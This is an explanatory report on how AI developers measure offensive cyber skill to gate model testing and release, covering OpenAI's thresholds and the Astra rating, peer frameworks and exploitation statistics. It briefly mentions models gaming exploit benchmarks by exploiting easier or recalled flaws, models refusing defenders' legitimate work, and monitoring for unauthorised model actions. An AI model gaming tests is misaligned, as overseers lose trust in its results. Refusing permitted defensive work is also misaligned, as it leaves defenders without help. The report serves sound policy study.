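# Which offensive cyber skill should decide how AI models are tested and released

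## What are the components of offensive cyber skill, and what does it mean to gate on one?

Offensive cyber skill is the ability to get into computer systems without permission and do things the owner would not want, such as copying files, locking them or stopping machinery. Large AI models now have a good deal of this skill, and the companies that build them measure it when deciding who may use a new model and how to test the model safely. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed a model named Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in September for defensive work such as checking code for flaws, and blocked it from writing attack code, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

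"Hacking ability" covers several skills. A person or a model may be very good at spotting mistakes in code and very bad at moving through a company's network. A rule that restricts models by their hacking ability has to measure something specific, and that choice determines which models it restricts and how early.

### One flaw, from mistake to ransom note

Suppose a small firm sells a program called Parcel, which hospitals use to send each other scans and patient records. Years ago, one of the firm's programmers made a mistake in the code that checks who is logging in. The mistake does no harm by itself, but it is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do.

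Then a security researcher finds the flaw. As long as Parcel's maker does not know about it, it is a zero-day. The researcher reports it, the maker publishes a patch, and the flaw gets its own CVE number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. From then on it is an n-day. Everyone can read about it, but many hospitals have not installed the patch. Someone else publishes a proof of concept, which is code that shows the flaw can be exploited.

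A criminal group reads all this and turns the demonstration into an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control. It makes the exploit reliable on the versions of Parcel that hospitals run, picks a hospital that has not installed the patch, and breaks in. From there it moves to other machines, copies the patient records, encrypts the originals and demands money. If the criminals had found the flaw before the researcher did, they would have had a zero-day exploit, and the hospital would have had no patch to install.

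At some point the flaw becomes a known exploited vulnerability, or KEV. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the best-known list of KEVs, and the security company VulnCheck keeps a separate one. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw to its list: a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw in real attacks, and a clear remedy. Publishing a proof of concept or scanning the internet for vulnerable machines does not count as exploitation, but a failed attack does, even against a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers. The list therefore shows which flaws attackers have tried to exploit, but not how much damage they did.

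### Three components, and where they run together

The researcher who found Parcel's flaw was doing discovery. Turning the flaw into a reliable way to break in was exploit development. Everything else the criminals did, from choosing the hospital to locking its files, was orchestration, which means planning and carrying out the many steps an attack needs to reach its goal.

Security specialists usually divide an attack into smaller parts. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use a seven-stage scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Orchestration covers most of these stages, so it is by far the broadest of the three components, and it is easy to test only part of it. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa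 (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, point out that existing evaluations often overlook evasion (staying hidden) and persistence (keeping access for a long time), two areas where they expect AI to be particularly effective.

Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber skills, divides these skills differently. Its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* separates finding new flaws in code from writing exploits for them. Since April 2025 it has also listed the skill of recognising that a particular machine has a known flaw, for instance by working out which version of a program it runs. This skill fits better under orchestration than discovery, because it reveals nothing new about the software. Irregular leaves planning and orchestration off its list because it regards them as general abilities that are not specific to cybersecurity, although it grants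 that weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back. That is reasonable for a list of cyber skills, but leaving them out of a rule about harm would be strange, because general abilities can contribute to harm too.

Discovery and exploit development overlap, because confirming that suspicious code is a real vulnerability often requires making the program misbehave, which is the start of an exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets toward a full exploit. It gave each model the patches for 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and defined 16 achievements in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the model reaches the faulty code. In the second, it triggers the flaw, typically with a crash. It then gains limited control inside the engine's protective boundary, then control outside it, and in the top tier it runs code of its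 own choosing. In May 2026, the eight publicly available models tested could routinely cause crashes, but only one reached the top tier, and on a single flaw. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had developed but not released to the public, reached it on 18 of the 41. Android Central reported that Astra had a perfect score by September.

The scores quickly became outdated, but the ladder still helps show where exploit development begins, which is above the crash. A crash mostly confirms that a flaw exists. Lee and Brumley complain that many tests count a crash as successful exploitation. A high "exploitation" score on such a test may show little more than skill at confirming flaws.

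A test of exploit development can also end up measuring discovery unless someone checks for it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to extend it into a working exploit. A second AI then reviews each apparent success, because the model can pass by finding and exploiting an easier flaw instead of the one it was given.

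A bigger limit on the scheme is that many attackers don't use a software flaw. Had the criminals bought a nurse's password, they could have skipped both discovery and exploit development. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of the breaches in its data began with an exploited vulnerability. That was the most common way in, but over two thirds of breaches began another way. Flaws matter even less once the intruder is inside. Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites a figure of 83% for the share of incidents in which intruders raised their privileges without exploiting a vulnerability. The Center counts badly configured systems separately, so part of that 83% would be vulnerabilities under the wider definition. The scheme has no separate component for stealing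 passwords or deceiving staff and counts both as orchestration.

One attacker does not need all the skills, either. Criminal groups specialise, with one group breaking into a network and handing the access to another that carries out the extortion. According to Kutscher in *M-Trends 2026*, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A model that is strong in one component and weak in the others could still add to the harm by filling one of these roles.

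### Uplift and bottlenecks

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than with the tools already available. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Capability uplift lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, such as a novice who can now break into a hospital's systems but couldn't before. Throughput uplift makes attacks faster and more numerous, as when a gang goes from attacking two hospitals a month to attacking twenty, perhaps without learning anything.

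How much uplift a model provides depends on the baseline. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk is that existing tools could not already cause the harm, and it gives the tools of 2021 as an example baseline. Almost any current model provides large uplift over those tools, but a new model may provide very little over the models anyone can use today. How much uplift should trigger action is also unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that its members' rules use terms like "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift and leave a good deal to each developer's judgment. The direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with, say, a search engine. Such trials are slower than automatic tests, but researchers do run them. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for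 offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a human uplift study carried out at the research institute RAND.

A bottleneck is the step whose cost or difficulty limits how many attacks happen. In an invented example, an attack takes 40 hours to find a flaw, 100 to write the exploit and 20 to carry out the rest, or 160 in all. A model that makes discovery instant cuts the total to 120 hours, so the same people can run a third more attacks. A model that makes exploit writing instant cuts it to 60, so they can run more than two and a half times as many. If the attackers take their flaws from the public catalogue, they already spend no time on discovery, and the discovery model gives them no uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues see this kind of change in costs as the main risk of advanced AI. Vulnerability research, exploit development and elaborate deception have been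 expensive enough to limit complex attacks to well-resourced groups, and AI might make that work cheap.

The hours a step takes matter, but some steps are also limited by how few people can do them. Removing one bottleneck makes the next-hardest step the new bottleneck, so a component that deserves little attention this year may deserve a lot next year.

### What a gate decides

A gate is a rule that makes a decision about a model depend on a measured result. People usually think of the decision on general release, which is whether anybody with an account can use the model. A gate can also determine whether a company restricts a capability to users it has vetted. For example, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved defenders fewer refusals when they look for flaws or analyse malware, but still blocks stealth and password theft. A gate may also determine which safeguards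 go with a release, such as filters that stop certain requests. These are all deployment gates, which govern who may use a model and for what.

A testing gate governs the conditions under which a developer may train or test a model, and its trigger can differ from that of a release gate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what that involved for Astra. After determining on August 7 that the model might be Critical, the company began monitoring every use of it with tools and required its strictest isolation for all work on it. Many training and testing jobs stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to the new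 environment. Monitoring alone used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

These decisions call for somewhat different evidence. A deployment gate mainly addresses what people might do with the model, so uplift matters most. A testing gate also addresses what the model itself might do while it runs, before any outsider has access to it. The baseline of existing hacking tools is largely irrelevant to that risk.

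### What makes a good measure for a gate

A measure that decides how AI models are tested and released should above all predict harm, and capability scores alone do not. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment must also consider whether attackers would adopt the model and how much damage they could do with it. A model can double its score on a step that was never a bottleneck for attackers without increasing harm.

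The chosen skill should also give warning early enough to act, since tighter isolation and better filters take time to build. This can conflict with the need to predict harm. Skills used early in an attack may appear sooner, but many steps remain between finding a flaw and locking a hospital's computers. Success at complete attacks is much closer to the harm, but it may stay at zero until shortly before it matters. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that tests of fully autonomous attacks hide a model's progress on the hard individual steps. Graded scores like Lee and Brumley's reduce this problem somewhat, because they show progress before full success.

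Test scores can also be unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum lists familiar problems: models may have seen the answers in training, scores cluster near the maximum until a test no longer separates good models from better ones, results depend on the tools that testers provide, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising whole attacks, may have no defenders. How long a model keeps trying can also distort its score. In ExploitGym, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, but Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task and Opus 4.6 spent 67, of the two hours allowed. It seems likelier that Opus 4.7 stopped early than that it had half the skill, so a gate that relied on this score alone would probably have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

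Finally, acting on the measure should not hurt defenders more than attackers. Every component has honest uses. Parcel's maker needs discovery to find its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that exploits help defenders judge how severe a flaw is, decide what to patch first and check that a protection works. Security teams also run whole simulated attacks on their own networks to see what gets through. Axios reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in the summer of 2026. A refusal hurts most when the person asking has no other tool, and that person may well be the hospital's technician rather than a member of the gang.

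OpenAI decides which risks to track by asking whether they are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Its list overlaps with the criteria used here on prediction and measurement, but it omits lead time and the burden on defenders, where the components of cyber skill may differ most.

### Four rival answers

One answer is to gate on discovery, because a model that finds many unknown flaws could arm attackers before a patch exists, and because this skill may give the earliest warning. Another is to gate on exploit development, on the view that a flaw is harmless until somebody can exploit it and that few people can do so against well-protected software. The case for gating on orchestration is that harm comes from attacks that reach their goal, with or without a software flaw. Tests of isolated tasks also miss the uncertainty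 of real campaigns and the way one step depends on another, as Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues. The last answer is to gate on the whole chain, judging all the components together. The Frontier Model Forum gives similar advice, calling the relevant capabilities "a constellation of factors" that developers should not view in isolation.

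## What do today's rules gate on?

AI companies write most of the rules on cyber skill themselves. Each publishes a framework describing the abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires them. OpenAI has unusually specific cyber thresholds, and in 2026 it applied the stricter one to a model for the first time.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The definition gives two ways it might do so: by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that would be useful in a real operation.

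A model is Critical if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits "of all severity levels" for them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise novel attack strategies against hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

So each level has an exploit branch and an operations branch, and either is enough. The exploit branch requires a model to both find flaws and write exploits for them. A model that read Parcel's code and listed every mistake in the login check but couldn't write an exploit would satisfy neither branch at either level. A model that couldn't find flaws would also fail the exploit branch, even if it could turn any published flaw into a reliable break-in, which is the skill the criminals needed to get into the hospital.

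The two branches of High follow the word "including", so they are examples rather than a complete list. A model that removed the difficulty of finding flaws could therefore count as High through discovery alone, but someone would first have to show that discovery is a bottleneck for attackers. Critical has no such wording, so discovery alone cannot trigger it.

The operations branch does not require a software flaw. A model that logged in with a nurse's stolen password, moved through the hospital's network and locked the files could count towards High if the hospital had reasonable defences. To count towards Critical, its strategy would also have to be novel. OpenAI's reason is that novel operations are rare and hard to predict, which generally makes them the most serious threat. That makes sense for a single spectacular attack, but a model that could run a familiar attack on hundreds of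 well-defended companies at once, without help, might never rise above High.

OpenAI does not specify how many systems are "many" or how much protection makes a system "hardened". It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a level, but no score decides this automatically. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which top management can accept or reject. OpenAI is trying to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

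At the Critical level, OpenAI's written rules require it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced this the next day and tightened its controls on the model before it was sure. OpenAI's framework commits the company to start on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

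The framework was unready in other ways too. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to revise it before any model reached Critical, but on August 18, 2026 the company was still promising a revision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI had decided it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

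OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3, after judging its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first Critical model and the most capable one it had broadly deployed. A Critical rating therefore raises the standard of protection the company has to meet before releasing a model, but doesn't prevent the release.

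OpenAI did not say which branch Astra satisfied, but its explanation points to the exploit branch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person directing each step. The main evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of working exploits for a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, built from flaws that Astra had found itself.

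Even for this branch the evidence was mixed. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, some by using previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of testers may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's may have pushed the model harder, since they let it use up to 64 helper agents. Either way, "many hardened critical systems" was a judgement call, and probably a sensible one for a company that had just seen its model break both a browser and an operating system.

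Less evidence supported the operations branch. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, and averaged 52% on separate evasion exercises. Neither result shows that it could carry out a novel strategy against a hardened target. Stronger evidence came in December, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range.

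Most of the internal changes had begun in August, so the rating affected the public mainly through access. Outside its trusted access programme, OpenAI restricts large-scale automated vulnerability research and the development of chained exploits. In the company's own tests, Astra normally completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks and 7.4% of red-teaming tasks, which are simulated attacks. With approval under Daybreak Blue, an access arrangement for defensive work, it completed 92% of the exploit tasks and 76.9% of the red-teaming tasks. Even with this access, it fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

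These restrictions do not exactly match the threshold. Discovery alone cannot make a model Critical, yet OpenAI restricts discovery when a user automates it at scale. The company also added monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model, which applies even when the user means no harm. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

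### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's wording is much looser. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the version in force in January 2026, which covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples are zero-day exploit chains, complex malware and extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. A model can qualify by enhancing a human attacker's work, and the target does not have to be hardened, so a model could qualify well before it met OpenAI's definition of Critical.

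In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general release. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start, so it gave a limited group of organisations access for defensive work. Anthropic's concern, which combined discovery and exploit development, was close to OpenAI's exploit branch. But Anthropic held back the whole model, while OpenAI released Astra and held back particular functions.

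As of January 2026, Google DeepMind's threshold is cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it by giving enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The definition doesn't name any component. Of the three companies' thresholds, this one is tied most closely to harm, which is the underlying concern, but it is also the hardest to test because no laboratory exercise measures expected harm directly. Google DeepMind partly addresses this problem with an alert threshold on its early-warning tests. A model that passes the alert threshold may be approaching level 1, which gives the company a reason to test the model more closely and start on safeguards.

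| Threshold | Component | Target difficulty | Autonomy required | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Discovery plus exploit development, or orchestration; other ways of removing a bottleneck may count | Reasonably hardened for orchestration; unspecified for exploits | The model automates the work | Many more attacks of existing kinds |
| OpenAI, Critical | Discovery plus exploit development, or orchestration with a novel strategy | Hardened; for exploits, many critical systems | No human help, or only a broad goal | Possible catastrophe caused by a single actor |
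| Anthropic (January 2026) | Any, with exploit chains, malware and intrusions as examples | Unspecified | None | Sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 (January 2026) | Any | Unspecified | None | Additional harm at severe scale |

### Why companies draw the lines where they do

Most companies base their gates on capability. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of the main options, the computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk estimates address danger directly, but developers struggle to make them reliably. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to assess reliably than risk.

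The Forum sees its members converging on two thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can run a whole attack without human help. The Forum also reports that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. The companies' wording usually requires both finding a new flaw and exploiting it, so this marker is not clear support for gating on discovery alone. Amazon's threshold, for instance, concerns a moderately skilled person who can find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. One of Meta's concerns automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical flaws before defenders can find and patch them.

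The closest thing to a discovery gate is in the policy of Magic, a smaller AI developer. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) includes this policy in its comparison of company thresholds. One of Magic's conditions is that the model makes finding new zero-days at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. Another is that the model is effective in real offensive operations, so the policy does not gate on discovery alone.

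Magic's focus on experts is unusual. The Forum acknowledges that most thresholds concern people with little skill and that frameworks generally neglect highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. A test designed to detect whether a model helps a novice run a simple attack may miss whether it helps an intelligence service get its exploits ten times faster. The Forum also finds little agreement on what counts as good security practice, so a word like "hardened" has no common meaning.

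The Forum recommends several kinds of evaluation to check whether a model does much better than existing resources at planning attacks, finding zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, moving through a network, and attacking a hardened target unaided. Nobody has yet worked out which combination of results should count as crossing a threshold. The Forum is an industry body describing its own members, so the gaps it admits are more informative than its claim of consensus.

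### What European law adds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must assess for their most powerful models. The description covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, and gives as examples automated discovery of flaws, exploit writing and the use of exploits in operations. The code therefore covers all three components, but it sets no capability threshold for any of them. Signatories define their own risk tiers, evaluate their models, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and add safeguards if it isn't.

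OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices match the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It builds on a separate company framework, which goes further than the law in some respects. The processes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to externally deployed models, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The Critical threshold, by contrast, applies throughout development. On this reading, the legal rules mainly gate deployment, and the gate on testing depends largely on what the company has promised.

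### The case against relying on capability benchmarks

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that many companies' thresholds are based only on capability benchmarks or narrow attack scenarios, with little connection to evidence of real harm. Whether the risk from a particular skill is tolerable may depend on the defences in place and what attackers are doing.

They also think that companies pay too much attention to novel threats. A developer watching for the complete takeover of a perfectly patched network may overlook gradual improvements in ordinary attacks, which could shift the balance between attackers and defenders sooner. This criticism applies directly to OpenAI's Critical level, but less to High, which concerns the volume of existing kinds of attack.

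Another complaint is that if a company compares each new model only with the previous ones, every step can look small while the total danger grows. In OpenAI's framework, the High threshold for biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, but the cyber thresholds give no date. The framework also lets competitors' behaviour influence the standard. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if it concludes that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its protection stronger than the rival's.

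Jackson and colleagues want thresholds that use probabilities instead of a yes or no. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with probabilities attached to the links. Their worked example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or spread malicious software. AI can make the messages more convincing, aim them better and send more of them, but it can also improve the filters that catch them. A network combines evidence on these points into an estimate of risk, and researchers can update the estimate as new evidence arrives.

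A rule can be more quantitative without going that far. OpenAI's original 2023 framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it saved operators more than twice the time on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues found no explanation. That seems a pity, because such a rule could connect a test to a bottleneck. If it were applied to the whole of the invented 160-hour attack, a model that made exploit writing instant would meet the threshold, but one that made discovery instant would not.

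The Forum's report, published a month after the Berkeley paper, partly answers it without responding to it directly. The Forum argues that developers can test capabilities, whereas estimates of future risk are complex and uncertain. That is a fair reason to measure capability, and a Bayesian network would not remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to supply the probabilities. It is a weaker reason to rely on benchmarks alone, which the Forum advises against.

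OpenAI gave more weight to its experts' supervised tests of Astra on real software than to the model's perfect score on the ExploitBench benchmark. It suspected that the score was inflated, partly because Astra had solved one task by recalling a different known flaw and exploiting that instead. For its safeguards, the company also examined whether Astra would make three disasters easier to cause: a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. OpenAI still based the Critical rating on its judgement of what Astra could do, and could assign it without estimating how many more attacks would follow.

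## Which vulnerabilities are exploited, and does finding more of them lead to more attacks?

Discovery is the easiest component to check against public records, because several organisations log both the flaws people find and those attackers use. If attackers were short of flaws to exploit, attacks should increase greatly in a year when people find many more flaws. People did find many more in 2026, probably in large part because of AI.

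### Many more flaws, a few more exploited

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 CVEs for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of CVEs published grew by 45% over the same period, so the ratio of newly exploited CVEs to newly published ones fell to 1.4%. In late 2023 it was 2.7%.

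The 1.4% ratio compares two different groups of flaws, so it is not the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw. A flaw published in 2021 and first exploited in 2026 counts among 2026's exploited flaws. The full edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), reports that 148 of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack, and 55 for more than four years.

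Tracking the CVEs published in a single period gives a better estimate. Attackers exploited roughly 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication. The equivalent counts were 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, so the number hardly changed even though many more CVEs were published. A ratio of 1.4% implies about 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, so attackers exploited about 0.6% of them within a month.

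Some of the growth came from Google's Chrome browser, which had 563% more CVEs by late spring than a year earlier, and from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had 157% more (Garrity, 2026, *The First CVE Wave*). GitHub, which issues CVEs for many open-source projects, was up 476%, and no single person or group had reported more than about 3% of GitHub's total. Garrity thinks AI tools are the most likely cause but does not attribute the whole rise to them.

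The security company Rapid7 found a similar pattern among serious flaws. Its *New Report* (2026) counts 8,539 of them in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited flaws held roughly steady at 40. Exploitation can also rise sharply without a comparable rise in discovery. The number of newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, before the big AI bug-finding programmes began (Rapid7, 2026).

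Google's data show a clearer rise in 2026. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month between January and August, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. According to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), the exploited flaws were still only one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026. Google's count is much smaller than VulnCheck's, which includes very old flaws and many in website plugins, so a rise in targeted attacks could stand out in Google's figures but barely show in VulnCheck's.

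Google also separates zero-days from n-days, which are flaws that have already been published. Exploited zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, so exploitation of published flaws nearly tripled. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published demonstrations. If so, finding more flaws does lead to more attacks, but indirectly, because a defender finds a flaw, the maker publishes a fix, and attackers learn about the flaw from the fix.

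### Which products attackers hit

Content management systems, the software that runs websites, accounted for a third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, and most of those were in WordPress plugins. Network edge devices, such as firewalls and the boxes that let staff connect from home, made up almost 14%, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Operating systems followed at nearly 9%, server software at 8% and AI products at almost 6%. Edge devices ranked first in 2025.

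These shares partly reflect who does the reporting. Security companies that specialise in WordPress began issuing large numbers of CVEs for plugins around 2024, and the count of exploited plugin flaws grew as well. Patchstack, one of those companies, was the first to report 70 of the 495.

CISA's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that CISA's list gained 245 flaws in 2025, while VulnCheck's gained 884. VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable machines as bait, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against those machines. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. CISA concentrates on products that US government agencies use, so its list can leave out a flaw that attackers use every day against small businesses.

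### What predicts exploitation

The best-known forecasting tool is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) from FIRST.org, an association of security teams. For each CVE, it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*. The model is trained on past exploitation, and its inputs include the product's maker, the flaw's type and age, and whether exploit code is public.

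An EPSS score measures how likely a flaw is to be attacked, not how much damage the attack would do. A flaw in a blog plugin can score higher than one in a hospital's records system. EPSS also scores only flaws with a published CVE, so it cannot cover the unknown flaws that people most worry AI will find. It is still useful for designing a release gate because it shows that some flaws are enormously more likely to be attacked than others.

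Whether a flaw is exploited depends heavily on how exposed the product is. Anyone on the internet can reach a website or a firewall, and those two kinds of product make up nearly half of VulnCheck's list. It also depends on how easy the flaw is to exploit. In the second quarter of 2026, 62% of the exploited flaws in Rapid7's data needed no action from a user, up from 53% a year earlier. That figure would be more informative if Rapid7's summary also gave the share for unexploited flaws. Rapid7 also found that attackers in 2025 favoured flaws that work before login and work every time.

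Reach is the number of victims an attacker can hit with a single exploit. A criminal who learns to break one popular plugin can attack thousands of sites, while a flaw in a program with forty users is seldom worth exploiting.

Public exploit code saves attackers work, but it has become harder to count. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, close to its total for all of 2025. Fake demonstrations written by AI are now common for well-known flaws, and many repositories contain no exploit code. A forecast that counted every repository as a working exploit would overrate the most publicized flaws.

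The number of flaws a model finds is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Finding a hundred flaws in obscure programs probably helps attackers less than finding one in a widely used firewall.

### Why the speed figures disagree

Three widely quoted figures for the typical time to exploitation look contradictory because they measure different things. VulnCheck puts the time at 80 days, Rapid7 at 5 days, and Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, at minus 7 days.

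| Figure | Flaws counted | Clock starts | Clock stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of 80 days, first half of 2026 (Garrity) | 495 flaws of any age, newly known to be exploited | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation |
| Median of 5 days, 2025 (Rapid7) | Flaws that reached CISA's list | Publication | CISA lists the flaw |
| Mean of −7 days, 2025 (Kutscher) | Exploited flaws that Google tracks, including zero-days | Patch release | First exploitation |

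Suppose criminals first use the Parcel flaw on March 1. The maker publishes the patch and the CVE on March 11, and CISA adds the flaw to its list on March 16. Mandiant would record minus 10 days, Rapid7 would record 5 days, and VulnCheck would count the flaw among those exploited on or before publication. Now suppose attackers also start using a website flaw that has been public for three years. VulnCheck would record three years, which would raise its median. The flaw would affect Rapid7's figure only if CISA listed it.

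Mandiant's figure is also a mean, so a few flaws that attackers used for months before a patch existed can pull it below zero. It does not show that attackers exploit the typical flaw a week before a patch exists. The mean also depends on the mix of flaws. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied were zero-days. The trend is still hard to dismiss, because the mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

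VulnCheck's median fell too, from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but much of the apparent acceleration comes from old flaws making up a smaller share of the total. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, flaws more than a year old fell from 36% of exploited flaws to 30%, while the share that attackers used within 31 days of publication barely changed, from 38% to 39%.

More recent figures from Rapid7 suggest that when attackers exploit a new flaw, they usually do so quickly. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the third quarter of 2026. The 71% is a share of exploitation, so it doesn't show how many new flaws attackers ignore.

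People often make this mistake with another statistic, that attackers exploit 28.3% of vulnerabilities within 24 hours of disclosure. That figure is almost certainly a share of exploited vulnerabilities. It cannot be a share of all CVEs, since even VulnCheck's broad list gains only 1.4 exploited flaws for every 100 new CVEs. VulnCheck's similar figure, the share of newly exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day the CVE came out, was 28.96% for 2025 and 23.43% for the first half of 2026. If 28.3% were a share of all CVEs, about 10,000 flaws would come under attack within a day of disclosure in half a year, when the real number is nearer 100.

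### How many breaches begin with a flaw

Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Mandiant's figure for its own cases is 32%. Rapid7, however, attributes 43.9% of incidents in 2025 to valid accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication and so needed only a password.

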